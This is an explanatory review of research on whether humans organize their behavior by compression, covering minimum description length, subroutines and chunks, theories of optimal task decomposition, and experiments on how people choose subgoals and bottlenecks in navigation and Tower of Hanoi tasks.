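# Evidence that humans structure their own behavior by compression

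## What compression, hierarchy and intention mean here

Human behavior is hierarchical. Small actions make up subtasks, and subtasks make up longer activities. In an example from *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014), turning on the stove is part of boiling water, which is part of cooking pasta. Psychologists and computer scientists have offered several explanations of why people divide activities where they do. According to one family of explanations, people compress their behavior, meaning that they settle on the organization that takes the fewest symbols to write down or needs the least memory and computation.

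The shortest description of what a person did may not show what the person was trying to do. Someone recording how a cook makes tomato sauce can shorten the record by writing out "slice a tomato" once and noting that the cook did it six times. The cook wanted sliced tomatoes. But if the cook often put down the knife, wiped their hands and picked up the knife again, writing out that sequence once would also shorten the record, even though the sequence was not one of the cook's goals. The observer sees only the actions. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* that nobody can observe the hierarchy in another person's head, so researchers usually infer it from indirect signs, such as slower responses or extra errors where one unit ends and the next begins.

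### The parts of an activity

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward how to act. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a pot of cold water on an unlit burner. An *action* moves the person from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *subgoal* is a state the person means to reach on the way to the final goal, and a *decomposition* divides a task into parts, each with its own subgoal.

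A *subroutine* is a stored course of action that a person can call as one unit. Reinforcement learning researchers call it an *option*, and Solway and colleagues define it by the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a function giving the probability of stopping in each state. "Boil water" can start wherever there is a pot and a working stove, and it stops when the water boils. Options can contain other options, so a hierarchy can have any number of levels. In Correa and colleagues' cooking example, preparing the tomatoes contains preparing one tomato, which contains slicing it.

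A *chunk* is a run of successive actions or items that a person stores and produces as one unit. A cook who opens the drawer, takes out a spoon and shuts the drawer, in that order every time, has a chunk. A chunk is more rigid than "boil water", which allows the cook to relight the burner if it goes out.

### Description length

*Description length* is the number of bits or symbols it takes to write something down in a stated code. *Minimum description length*, or MDL, is a rule for choosing among hypotheses by that measure. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen first published it in 1978. In its earliest and simplest version, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the rule picks the hypothesis H that minimizes

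L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number it takes to describe the data D with the hypothesis's help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) presents the same sum as a message: the sender transmits the model first, then the data in a code based on that model. A richer hypothesis makes the first part longer, so it wins only if it shortens the second part by more.

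Take a person who can perform four actions, A, B, C and D, and who performs ABCDABCDABCD. With four symbols, 2 bits each are enough (00, 01, 10 and 11), so the twelve actions cost 24 bits. Now store ABCD as a chunk and call it X. Writing out the chunk costs 8 bits. The record shrinks to XXX, and because the code now has five symbols, each call costs log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Three calls come to about 7 bits, for a total of 15. (A working code would also need a few bits to mark where the chunk ends. The sum leaves them out.)

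| Times ABCD occurs | Bits, written out in full | Bits, with ABCD stored as a chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 24 | 15.0 |

If ABCD occurs only once, storing it takes slightly more bits than writing it out. Whether storing it saves bits also depends on the rest of the person's behavior, because adding a fifth symbol makes every other action take slightly more bits to write. If ABCD occurs twice among eight other actions, storing it reduces the total from 32 bits to 31.2. If it still occurs twice but among twelve other actions, storing it increases the total from 40 bits to 40.5.

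More probable things get shorter codes. Something with probability p gets a code of log₂(1/p) bits, so one of four equally likely actions gets a 2-bit code. Chater and Vitányi, in *Simplicity*, trace this result to Claude Shannon's information theory. Because these lengths are logarithms, adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities. The hypothesis with the smallest L(H) + L(D | H) therefore has the largest P(H) × P(D | H), the product that Bayes' rule uses to rank hypotheses after seeing the data. In the example, the chunk saves about 9 bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly 500 to 1 in its favor.

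Those odds depend on the choice of code. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and quite a short one in another. If the person performs ABCD a hundred times, storing the chunk X and calling it a hundred times takes about 240 bits in the code above. If we add a "repeat" instruction and use a standard code for whole numbers, the chunk and the count take about 22 bits, not counting the instruction itself. The two descriptions fit the same behavior, but in the first the person chooses X a hundred times, and in the second the person starts a loop once.

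A theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a sequence differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence. But Grünwald notes that this is little help with small samples, such as one evening's cooking. The observer also has to fix the code before watching, because a code chosen afterwards can shorten any run of coin tosses to a single "1". If the code is chosen in advance, the chance of shortening a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

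Grünwald treats MDL's preference for short descriptions as a strategy for inference that can be useful even when the world is not simple. It does not require a belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. So an observer may benefit from compressing a record of behavior even if the person who produced it did not compress anything.

### Three quantities that go by the name of compression

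In the ABCD example, compression means shortening a description of actions. Researchers also use "compression" to mean reducing the computation needed to find a plan, or reducing the amount of information about the state that a policy uses. These goals can lead to different ways of organizing behavior, so evidence that people compress in one sense is not necessarily evidence that they compress in the others.

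Correa and colleagues measure description length in instructions rather than bits. Their participants write programs that guide a robot around a grid to switch on lights. One task takes 18 instructions without a subroutine. The program shrinks to 13 instructions if it calls a four-instruction subroutine (walk, walk, walk, activate light) three times. The robot still takes 18 steps, so a shorter program doesn't necessarily mean a shorter route.

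Planning effort is the computation needed to find a plan, usually counted in search steps. If a new recipe takes ten steps and the cook has three options at each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. If the cook knows one state that the dish must pass through after step five, each half has only 243 possibilities, so the cook needs to search 486 at most. But the finished plan is still ten actions long, and writing down the halfway state makes its description longer. Storing a routine that the cook performs every night, by contrast, may save many bits, but it saves no search because the cook already knows the plan. Solway and colleagues, who score hierarchies by Bayesian model selection, treat code length and search time as separate quantities and show that under their assumptions the same hierarchy minimizes both. If those assumptions fail, different hierarchies may minimize each.

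*Policy complexity* is the mutual information between states and actions, or how many bits about the state the choice of action carries. If a sauce tastes flat half the time, a cook who tastes it and adds salt only when it is flat uses 1 bit per choice. A cook who always adds salt and a cook who decides by tossing a coin both use no information about the sauce, but the record of the coin-tosser's choices is almost impossible to compress. Low policy complexity can therefore go with a long description. Chunks can lower policy complexity because a person running one can stop looking. Correa and colleagues describe a theory of this kind, in which the benefit comes from ignoring perceptual information while the chunk runs. If the burner lights at the first try, a cook who checks the flame and a cook who doesn't may leave identical records, with identical description lengths.

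The word "chunk" can mislead because chunks vary in how much information they carry. In *The Magical Number Seven*, Miller (1956) asked whether immediate memory holds a fixed number of bits. People recall about seven decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, or about 23 bits in total. If that were the limit, they should recall only two or three random English words, which carry about 10 bits each. In an experiment by Hayes, people recalled about five words and about nine binary digits. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks and that this limit hardly depends on the bits in each. A person can therefore remember more by packing more information into each chunk. Sidney Smith practiced renaming groups of binary digits (101 as 5, for example) until he could repeat back about 40 binary digits in a row.

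Smith was holding the same information in fewer pieces. Forty binary digits without a pattern take 40 bits to describe however they are renamed, so he had not shortened their description. Evidence that people form chunks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they minimize description length.

### Chunks and intentions

An *intention* is a subgoal that the person would report, or would still pursue by another route if something blocked the usual one. If the stove fails and the cook fetches an electric kettle, then boiling water was an intention. The spoon-and-drawer chunk ends with a shut drawer, but if the drawer sticks open, the cook will probably just start stirring. The cook stores and performs the chunk as one unit, but does not want the drawer shut for its own sake.

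This fits an account of habit that Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) tested in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*. In their account, a goal-directed process chooses between single actions and whole habitual sequences to reach a goal. The goal explains why the person started the sequence, but the later steps follow because they are tied to the earlier ones. The account therefore predicts that a habitual first choice will be followed by a habitual action.

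People can also have intentions without chunks. A person may want sweet, milky coffee every morning but add the sugar before the milk on some days and after it on others. *We do as we construe* uses this example to argue against models in which a unit for the whole task activates units for smaller acts in fixed positions, because even this small swap might require an entirely separate routine. Its own results showed hierarchical organization in situations where the higher level did not determine which steps came where. An observer looking for repeated sequences of actions could miss such an intention, even when it is the same every day.

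Choosing the shortest description can also put a boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the person repeating ABCD reaches something worth having at each D, and the observer arrives late, leaves early and sees CDABCDABCDAB. Storing CDAB as the chunk takes about 15 bits, as before. Storing ABCD, the unit that ends at the goal, takes about 22 because it leaves loose actions at both ends. The shorter description ends every unit at B, where the person gained nothing.

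### Early history

The idea that behavior has this kind of structure was partly a reaction to theories that explained sequences as chains, with each act triggering the next. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley argued that no such chain accounts for the order of words in a sentence, and that "all skilled acts" raise the same problem, even reaching and grasping. He proposed that "generalized schemata of action" determine the order of specific acts, in passages reprinted in Language Log's *Ideas and actions*. Miller's paper on chunks followed in 1956. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), Miller, Galanter and Pribram replied to the behaviorists, who described stimuli and responses but left out whatever happened in between. Their basic unit of behavior was Test-Operate-Test-Exit. For example, a cook tastes the soup, adds salt, tastes again and stops when it is right. In 1962 Herbert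 Simon tied hierarchy to short description with an array of 64 letters that takes only 35 symbols to write once each repeated block has a name. Nick Chater later developed simplicity into a general hypothesis about the mind. In 2003 Chater and Vitányi proposed that people prefer whichever pattern gives the shortest code for what they perceive. As evidence, they cited the finding that code length closely predicts how fast people learn logical concepts such as "A or B or C". They conceded that the hypothesis is hard to test directly, because its predictions depend on how the mind represents the data, which is in dispute, and because people may prefer the simplest pattern but fail to find it.

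## Theories of the best way to divide a task

To test whether people compress their behavior, researchers must first work out what well-compressed behavior would look like. The two main theories represent a person's world as a graph, in which each point is a state and each line is an action leading from one state to another. A task is a pair of points, a start and a goal. Solway and colleagues look for the subroutines that allow the shortest description of the solutions to all the person's tasks. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) looks for the subgoals that let the person find good plans with little computation. The two theories often pick the same subgoals, but they differ on tasks that occur only once and on whether a longer route can be worth taking because it is easier to plan.

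### Scoring a hierarchy

A poor hierarchy can be worse than none. Solway and colleagues simulated learners that found their way by trial and error through a grid of four rooms. Learners with a subroutine for reaching each doorway found the shortest path much sooner than learners without subroutines, but learners whose subroutines led into the corners took much longer than those without any.

To define the best hierarchy, they use Bayesian model selection, a statistical method for comparing explanations of the same data. Each candidate hierarchy is a model. The data are the optimal solutions to the person's tasks, written out as a list of states with the action taken in each. A hierarchy's score is its *model evidence*, the probability that a policy picked at random from those the hierarchy allows would produce exactly these solutions:

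P(data | hierarchy) = Σ P(data | policy) × P(policy | hierarchy)

The sum runs over every policy the hierarchy allows. Solway and colleagues treat these policies as equally likely and consider only those that always make the same choice in the same state. Each policy either reproduces the data or doesn't, so the evidence is the fraction of policies that reproduce it.

To calculate that fraction, think of a policy as a set of forms with a blank for each choice. Each task has a top-level form, whose blanks can hold single actions or subroutines. Each subroutine has a form of its own, which all tasks share and whose blanks can hold only single actions. Now read through the solutions one step at a time. Whenever a step settles a blank that had n possible entries, only one in n of the remaining policies still fits. At a state with *a* actions and *o* available subroutines, there are four cases:

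- If the step settles a top-level blank, n = a + o.
- If it settles a blank inside a subroutine, n = a.
- If it is the first step of a subroutine's first use, it settles one blank of each kind, and n = (a + o) × a.
- If it settles nothing new, n = 1.

The evidence is the product of 1/n over all the steps. Subroutines can raise it in two ways. While a subroutine runs, the top-level blanks for the states it passes through can hold anything, so those steps rule out fewer policies. Once one task has filled in a subroutine's blanks, later tasks can call the subroutine without filling them in again.

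The candidate subroutines come from dividing the graph into connected regions. Each region has one subroutine for every outside state that a person can reach in one step from the region, and reaching that state is the subroutine's subgoal. A person can call the subroutine at the region's entrances, or at the start of a task that begins inside it.

### An example

Suppose crossing a region takes 5 steps, with 3 possible actions at each, and ten of a person's tasks cross it by the same path. Without a subroutine, the person has to choose all five actions separately for each task. Each choice requires log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so the ten crossings require about 79 bits.

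If the crossing is stored as a routine, its five steps need to be specified only once, which takes about 8 bits. Each of the ten tasks then requires one choice at the entrance, among four options (the three actions and the routine). That takes 2 bits per task, or 20 in all, so the total drops to about 28 bits.

Like the stored chunk ABCD, the routine makes other choices cost more. Where it is available, a choice that does not use it takes 2 bits instead of 1.6, and the extra 0.4 bits can add up:

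| Other choices made where the routine is available | Total bits without the routine | Total bits with the routine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 28 |
| 100 | 238 | 228 |
| 200 | 396 | 428 |

The routine stops saving anything at about 124 such choices. If only two tasks crossed the region, ten such choices would cancel the saving. The best hierarchy therefore depends on the *task distribution*, how often each task occurs in the person's world. An observer who saw all ten crossings but did not know what else the person does from the same starting points could not tell whether the routine was worth storing.

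### Why the shortest code also gives the shortest search

The hierarchy with the highest evidence gives the solutions their shortest code, because code length is the logarithm of one over the evidence. To connect this to search, suppose a person who does not know the solutions tries policies at random until one works. If a fraction p of the policies work, the person will need 1/p attempts on average. Guessing the five-step crossing takes an average of 3⁵ = 243 attempts. Once the person has a routine for the crossing, guessing that they should call it takes an average of only 4.

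The product of the expected attempts for all the tasks and subroutines equals one over the evidence, so the hierarchy that makes the evidence largest makes this product smallest. Solway and colleagues state the result in terms of the geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying n numbers and taking the nth root. Across the four divisions of the four-room grid they compared, the mean number of attempts ranged from 685, for the division at the doorways, to 65,947.

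A hierarchy with a lower geometric mean can require more searching overall. For example, if one hierarchy requires 100 attempts for each of two tasks, its geometric mean is 100. If another requires 10 attempts for one task and 900 for the other, its geometric mean is about 95, but it requires 910 attempts in total rather than 200.

The proof also assumes that the optimal solutions are known, since they are the data. It scores hierarchies against a fixed set of tasks, which in all of Solway and colleagues' examples contains the shortest path between every pair of states. The guarantees hold for other sets of tasks, but the best hierarchy may differ between sets.

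In these examples, subroutines can call only single actions, not each other, so the hierarchy has two levels. Solway and colleagues imposed this limit to keep the computation manageable, but the guarantees extend to deeper hierarchies.

A stored routine saves bits only if the person takes the same path every time, so the theory also needs an assumption about which path the person takes when several are equally short. Solway and colleagues broke ties by adding small random weights to the lines of the graph. In some graphs, the best division then depended on how the ties were broken, and in the four-room grid it sometimes set apart a single state near the middle of a room. To avoid this, they generated 100,000 sets of shortest paths and chose the one whose traffic over each line came closest to the average over all possible shortest paths.

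In Solway and colleagues' examples, the best divisions fall at *bottleneck states*, which many routes between communities must pass through. A *community* is a set of states with many links to one another and few to the rest of the graph. A doorway is a bottleneck between two rooms. The best divisions also fall at bottlenecks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three posts without putting a disk on a smaller one. The best hierarchy there has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Methods that look directly for communities often find similar divisions with less computation, but Solway and colleagues note that the two approaches won't always give the same divisions.

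### Subgoals that save search

Correa and colleagues base their theory on the effort of planning. Someone leaving work for the post office may find it easier to plan a route to a familiar café and then one from there to the post office. Whether the café is a good subgoal depends on how far out of the way it is and how much thinking it saves. The theory has three nested levels.

1. In *action-level planning*, a search algorithm finds a route from the current state s to a subgoal z. The value of doing so, R(s, z), is minus the expected length of the route, minus the expected run-time of the search.
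2. In *subtask-level planning*, the person picks the sequence of subgoals with the highest total value. The value of a state is V(s) = max [R(s, z) + V(z)], where z can be any available subgoal or the goal itself. The value at the goal is zero.
3. In *task decomposition*, the person settles on one set of subgoals to use for every task in the environment. The best set has the highest V(s) on average over the task distribution.

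Suppose the direct route to the post office takes 10 steps, and finding it takes 60 steps of search, for a value of −70. The route through the café takes 12 steps, but each half takes only 15 steps of search to find, for a value of −42, so the café route is better. This detour does not fit Solway and colleagues' theory, because their data contain only shortest paths. The café's advantage depends on the formula counting one step of search the same as one step of walking. If a step of search counted one-twentieth as much, the direct route would be better, at −13 to −13.5.

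The theories also differ about tasks that occur only once. In the region-crossing example, a routine used in only one task increases the description length from about 8 bits to 10. Under Correa and colleagues' theory, a subgoal can still help with such a task, because the person plans every task from scratch and the subgoal reduces the search by splitting it up.

How much a subgoal shortens the search depends on the search method. *Breadth-first search* looks at all the states one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. On an open grid, the number of states within a given distance grows roughly as the square of that distance, so two searches of half the length cover about half as many states as one long search. In an earlier paper, *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020) found that the best single subgoal on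 one grid cut breadth-first search from 49 states to 26. A subgoal also cut the search from 28 states to 13 for A\*, an algorithm that uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next.

A *random walk* gets no such benefit. It moves to a neighboring state at random until it reaches the goal. Unless every route to the goal passes through the subgoal, adding one makes the walk longer on average, because the walk may reach the goal before it finds the subgoal. For example, a random walk around the corners of a square takes 4 steps on average to reach the opposite corner. Reaching one particular neighboring corner takes 3 steps on average, and getting from there to the goal takes another 3, so using that neighbor as a subgoal raises the average to 6. Correa and colleagues therefore had to require the planner to use at least one subgoal to get any predictions from the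 random-walk version of the theory.

The best location for a subgoal can also change with the algorithm. In the 2020 simulations of the Tower of Hanoi, the best three subgoals for breadth-first search were one bottleneck state and two states near it. For A\*, the two best sets each consisted of three bottleneck states in separate communities. A\* could move efficiently between such distant points because it estimated how far apart two arrangements of the disks were by counting the changes between them, ignoring the rules.

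On a ten-state graph with an obvious bottleneck, breadth-first search did no better with any subgoal than without one. It never visits a state twice, so a single search takes at most ten steps, and a subgoal can save little. *Iterative deepening* follows one path at a time up to a limit of one step, then starts over with a limit of two, then three, and so on. It has to remember only its current path, but it visits the same states many times. With this algorithm, the bottleneck in the same graph becomes a good subgoal. Correa and colleagues compare iterative deepening to a method that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot described in chess players. But they don't know which algorithm people use, and the theory's predictions depend on the algorithm.

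### Comparing the theories on every small graph

Most earlier comparisons used a few hand-picked graphs, typically with two or three communities joined at a bottleneck. Nearly every theory predicts that people will choose the bottleneck as a subgoal in such graphs, so finding that they do supports all of those theories equally.

Correa and colleagues therefore compared the theories on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states. They assumed that every pair of start and goal was equally likely. For each graph, they scored each state as a subgoal under each theory and calculated the correlation between each pair of theories' scores. They then averaged the correlations over the graphs.

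The comparison included two simple measures of how central a state is. *Degree centrality* is the number of neighbors a state has. *Betweenness centrality* is how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states, though Correa and colleagues also count paths that begin or end there. By their count, in a corridor of five states, the middle one lies on 8 of the 10 shortest paths, its two neighbors on 7 each, and the two ends on 4 each. The middle state therefore has the highest betweenness centrality, but all three inner states have the same degree centrality because each has two neighbors.

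Planning with iterative deepening agreed closely with betweenness centrality. Nobody has proved that they must agree, but a plausible reason is that a state on many shortest paths can divide up the search for many different tasks without making the routes longer. Planning with a random walk agreed closely with degree centrality, and both agreed moderately with QCut, which uses the graph's overall pattern of links to split it into two groups.

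Three theories did not closely match any other: planning with breadth-first search, Solway and colleagues' theory, and a 2020 theory by Tomov and colleagues in which people infer clusters of densely linked states. In an asymmetric graph where the bottleneck is a single state, iterative deepening and betweenness centrality both favor that state. Tomov and colleagues' theory favors whichever division cuts the fewest links, even if the bottleneck is then away from the boundary. In a graph without clear communities, iterative deepening and betweenness centrality favor two states from which a person can reach any other in at most two steps, while Tomov and colleagues' theory spreads its predictions thinly over many states.

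Some of the disagreement with Solway and colleagues may come from how Correa and colleagues adapted their theory, which divides a graph into regions but does not rank individual states as subgoals. When a route crosses from one region to another, the subgoal could be the last state in the old region or the first in the new one. Correa and colleagues gave every state on a boundary the same score and every other state zero. When a graph allowed it, they also excluded divisions that had only one region or included a region with no interior. These choices matter in lopsided graphs but make little difference in a symmetric graph with two communities.

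### Two related theories

McNamee, Wolpert and Lengyel (2016), in *Efficient state-space modularization for planning*, also minimize a description length, but of the search rather than the solution. They imagine a planner that moves at random until it reaches the goal, and calculate the expected length of a code for its path. A state with many exits adds a lot to this length because the planner could go many ways, while a one-way corridor adds nothing, however long it is. They then divide the states into modules, so that the planner can first look for a sequence of modules and then for a path through each. The best division minimizes the total description length of the search across modules and the searches within them. The calculation needs the graph and the task distribution, but not the optimal solutions.

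McNamee and colleagues compared their method of dividing tasks with that of Solway and colleagues in two environments. Their method divided an open space into several modules, while Solway and colleagues' method left it whole. In an environment with a corridor, their method made the corridor a separate module, while the other produced only two regions. Their division gave a shorter planning description for all 240 tasks there, by about 262 bits on average. But when they scored both divisions by model evidence, Solway and colleagues' division did better. Each division is better by the measure it was designed for, so the claim that people minimize description length can't be tested until someone specifies what is being described.

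Neither method counts the information needed to record which state belongs to which region. McNamee and colleagues give a formula for this amount, by which recording a division of eight states into two modules would take 11 bits. They leave it out because it is small compared with the information needed for planning in their environments, and because it takes up long-term memory more than the short-term memory a person plans with.

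McNamee and colleagues also offer some indirect evidence. In an earlier study, University of Toronto students imagined walking between places on their campus. The longer the route, the faster they covered it in imagination compared with real walking, though the gain leveled off for long routes. McNamee and colleagues' simulated planner showed a similar curve, but the match is loose because the simulation used a map of Soho in London and produced much smaller gains.

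Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016), in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, develop a theory they first proposed in 2015. They argue that good subgoals are those that let a person plan and act with less information. Their method samples possible subgoals while working on a new problem and favors those that leave subproblems with short descriptions. It chooses subgoals for one problem at a time, whereas Solway and colleagues choose a set of subroutines for a whole collection of tasks. In the four-room grid, the method took fewer inference steps with subgoals than without them, and found more compact programs for controlling behavior. The 2016 paper applies the theory to the Tower of Hanoi, including the trouble some patients have when they must move away from the goal to reach it.

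### From the best division to the one people use

These theories work out the best way for a person to divide tasks, given the tasks they face and the effort involved. Whether people actually divide tasks this way requires separate evidence. People may also be unable to calculate the best division directly. To calculate it under Solway and colleagues' theory, a person would need to have already solved all the tasks that the subroutines are supposed to make easier. Solway and colleagues do not propose that people do this, and they leave open how people might arrive at the same result. Correa and colleagues point out that searching through every possible set of subgoals takes more computation than solving the task.

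People might instead use a shortcut, such as betweenness centrality. Calculating it exactly requires the shortest paths between all pairs of states, but a rough estimate is much easier to get. Someone who has made many efficient trips between randomly chosen places could just remember which places came up most often. They would usually identify the bottleneck this way, without compressing anything or comparing the effort different plans require.

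## Experiments on the subgoals people choose

People who pick a bottleneck as a subgoal might be shortening a description, reducing search, or just remembering a place they often pass through. An experiment can tell these explanations apart only if they predict different choices. They mostly predict the same choices in the experiments that Solway and colleagues ran alongside their theory, which tested whether people notice bottlenecks and plan around them. Later researchers either kept the map the same and changed the trips people practiced, or used many maps on which the theories predict different choices.

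### Finding and using a bottleneck

In the first experiment, Solway and colleagues taught 40 adults the layout of a town with ten locations, each with its own icon. The participants never saw a map. The computer highlighted one icon in a shuffled display, and the participant had to click on that location's three neighbors, trying again until all three were right. Training lasted 40 to 55 minutes. The town had two groups of five locations, joined by a single link. Every location had three neighbors and came up about equally often, so neither factor distinguished the two ends of that link from the other locations.

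The participants then learned that they would earn points for making deliveries between random locations in as few steps as possible. Before starting, they had to choose a site for a bus stop, which they could reach in one step from anywhere in town. After an adjustment for chance, they put the two bottleneck locations first 4.4 times as often as the other locations. If that figure is per location, about half of the participants chose a bottleneck.

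So people can find a bottleneck from purely local information. The result is weaker evidence about subgoals, because the bottleneck is the best site for a bus stop whether or not a person divides journeys into parts. Each end of the link is 1.9 steps from the other nine locations on average, compared with 2.3 or 2.9 for the remaining locations. A participant with a rough sense of which places were central could have chosen well without compressing anything. Solway and colleagues acknowledged that the bus stop might have prompted an unusual way of thinking about the town and left it out of the other experiments.

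In the second experiment, ten people made deliveries in a town of 19 locations, with one location in the middle connecting the two halves. These participants saw a map from time to time, which made this bottleneck easy to spot. On some trials they saw all the icons at once, with a start and a destination marked, and had to click on every location along a shortest route, in any order. On others they had to click on just one such location. When the trip went from one half to the other, they tended to click on the bottleneck first, or to choose it as their only answer. Solway and colleagues concluded that people first plan how to get from one region to the next and fill in the steps later. But every route between the halves passes through the bottleneck, so it was always a correct answer on these trips, and participants found out after each trial whether they had been right.

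That explanation doesn't work as well for the third experiment, in which 21 people answered yes-or-no questions about the same town. Each question named a start, a destination and a third location, and asked whether the participant would pass through the third location on the way. People answered faster when the third location was the bottleneck than when it was next to the bottleneck, whether the correct answer was yes or no. Someone who plans by region can rule out the bottleneck immediately for a delivery within one half of town, but has to think about the route to rule out a location in that half. Participants got 98% of the questions right, and differences in how often each location had come up did not explain the effect.

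These response times are evidence that people plan by region even when nobody asks them for a subgoal. They don't show why people settled on those regions, because nearly every theory predicts that people will divide this town at the same place.

The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi. Thirty-five people played a computer version with three beads of equal size, whose colors determined which could rest on which. In some problems, two solutions tied for shortest. One solution moved the most restricted bead (the equivalent of the largest disk) once, and so crossed one boundary between the regions of the optimal hierarchy. The other moved it twice and crossed two. Seventeen people mostly chose the solution with one crossing, seven mostly chose the one with two, and 11 favored neither. If each of the 24 people with a preference had been equally likely to favor either solution, the chance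 of 17 or more favoring the single crossing would have been about 3%.

Solway and colleagues had predicted this preference by assuming that holding subgoals in memory takes effort. This effort differs from both the length of the code for all the solutions and the number of search steps, so the result supports their account of planning more directly than it supports their measure of description length. A player who simply disliked moving the awkward bead twice would have made the same choice.

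### Planning with groups that people have been taught

In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* (2016), Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues tried to measure how demanding a plan is while people carry it out. They trained participants on an invented subway with four colored lines. Two days later, the participants made journeys through it in a brain scanner, pressing a key for each step. They had no map, and no colors showed which line they were on. The analysis covered 20 people, who made about 89 journeys each.

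Suppose the destination is six stations away, with one change of line. Someone planning station by station has six things to keep track of, while someone planning by line has only the change, because they otherwise just stay on the train. Balaguer and colleagues call the number of things to keep track of the plan's complexity, or description length. They count it in stations or lines rather than bits, and include only the part of the plan still to be carried out.

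Participants responded more slowly when they had more line changes ahead of them. Once the analysis accounted for this, neither the number of stations left nor the number of exchange stations, where two lines meet, made a detectable difference. Participants often rode through an exchange station without changing, so the number of places where they could have changed lines did not explain the slowing. Activity in two areas at the back of the prefrontal cortex and in front of the motor cortex also rose with the number of line changes left.

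Participants also slowed down on journeys that doubled back. If a station is four blocks away on the map but takes eight steps to reach, Balaguer and colleagues say the journey has a U-turn cost of four. This cost depends on the geometry of the map, which a plan written as a list of lines would leave out.

The participants did not have to discover the groups, because the training showed them the lines in color. Every change of line during training took an extra key press and a one-second wait, so they may have learned to treat changes as slow and effortful. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people use a grouping they already have. Balaguer and colleagues also could not separate the effort of holding a plan in mind from the effort of working it out again along the way, so the slower responses could reflect the length of the stored plan, the effort of search, or both.

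### Changing the tasks but not the map

If people group places only by how they connect, the trips they practice should make no difference. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, tested this with a theory in which people assume that the world comes in clusters and work backward from what they observe to the likeliest clusters. The theory ranks each possible clustering by

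P(clusters) × P(map | clusters) × P(tasks | clusters) × P(rewards | clusters)

- P(clusters) balances a preference for few clusters against a preference for small ones.
- P(map | clusters) is high when most links fall within clusters. Two states in the same cluster have a link with probability *p*, and two states in different clusters have one with a lower probability, *pq*. Each pair of connected clusters also has one guaranteed link, called a bridge.
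- P(tasks | clusters) is high when trips usually start and end in the same cluster.
- P(rewards | clusters) is high when states in the same cluster pay similar amounts.

Since code lengths are negative logarithms of probabilities, the most probable clustering also gives the shortest combined description of the clusters, the map, the tasks and the rewards. Here people compress their picture of the world rather than their actions or their search.

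Once the clusters are in place, the person plans a route from cluster to cluster and works out steps only within the current cluster. Tomov and colleagues calculate that this takes on the order of 19 units of time and memory with a billion states and an efficient hierarchy nine levels deep, compared with a billion for ordinary breadth-first search. But the planner ignores every link between clusters except the bridges, so it can miss a shortcut.

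In the first of their eight experiments, 87 people learned a subway whose ten stations formed a ring. A ring has no bottlenecks or communities, and all its stations are equally central. They practiced 80 trips. A quarter went from station 1 to station 3, a quarter from 4 to 6, a quarter from 10 to 7, and the rest were random. According to the theory, this practice should produce the clusters 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10.

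The participants then had to travel from station 6 to station 1, which takes five steps in either direction. The route through station 5 crosses one cluster boundary, and the route through station 7 crosses two. Fifty-eight of the 87 participants set off toward station 5. They had often arrived at station 6 from station 5 during practice, but none of the three repeated trips had taken them from station 6 to station 5.

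Other experiments repeated the test with the whole map in view, or with one station removed so that the route through station 5 was one step longer than the other. Some participants practiced only random trips.

| Stations in the ring | Map | Practice | Set off toward station 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (routes equal) | hidden | grouped trips | 58 of 87 (67%) |
| 10 (routes equal) | visible | grouped trips | 51 of 77 (66%) |
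| 9 (route via 5 longer) | hidden | grouped trips | 53 of 78 (68%) |
| 9 (route via 5 longer) | visible | grouped trips | 52 of 119 (44%) |
| 9 (route via 5 longer) | visible | 20 random trips | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| 9 (route via 5 longer) | visible | 80 random trips | 22 of 88 (25%) |

When people could see the map, practicing grouped trips nearly doubled the share who took the longer route. That share was still less than half, while the theory had predicted about two-thirds. Tomov and colleagues suggest that many people plan step by step when they can see a simple map, and don't need clusters.

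Each participant made only one choice that counted in these tests, so the results describe groups, not individuals. In the first experiment, a third of the participants following the clusters while the rest chose at random would be enough to produce the result.

People might also have gone toward station 5 because they had come to associate it with station 6. To check this, Tomov and colleagues gave 127 people practice trips that should lead them to cluster station 2 with 3 and station 4 with 5, but leave stations 1 and 6 outside those clusters. The route through station 5 then crossed three boundaries, and the route through station 7 crossed two. By the third test, 75 of the 127 (59%) went toward station 7, which is only just more than chance would explain. When the practice trips changed to those of the first experiment, the preference shifted back toward station 5. Participants were also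 slower on steps that crossed a boundary than on steps within a cluster, even when they had practiced both about equally often.

The results show that practice affects which places people group together, but it is less clear what people do with the groups. Tomov and colleagues note that participants might just have preferred to stay in their current cluster, without planning a route between clusters.

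These experiments rule out any theory in which subgoals depend only on the map. The ring experiments do not rule out Solway and colleagues' theory of shortest codes or Correa and colleagues' planning-cost theory, provided that both are applied to the tasks people actually faced. Tomov and colleagues count the experiments against the shortest-code theory because it assumes a fixed set of tasks. But the theory can be applied to any set of tasks, and Tomov and colleagues did not calculate what it predicts for the trips their participants practiced. The predictions of the planning-cost theory also depend on how often each task occurs.

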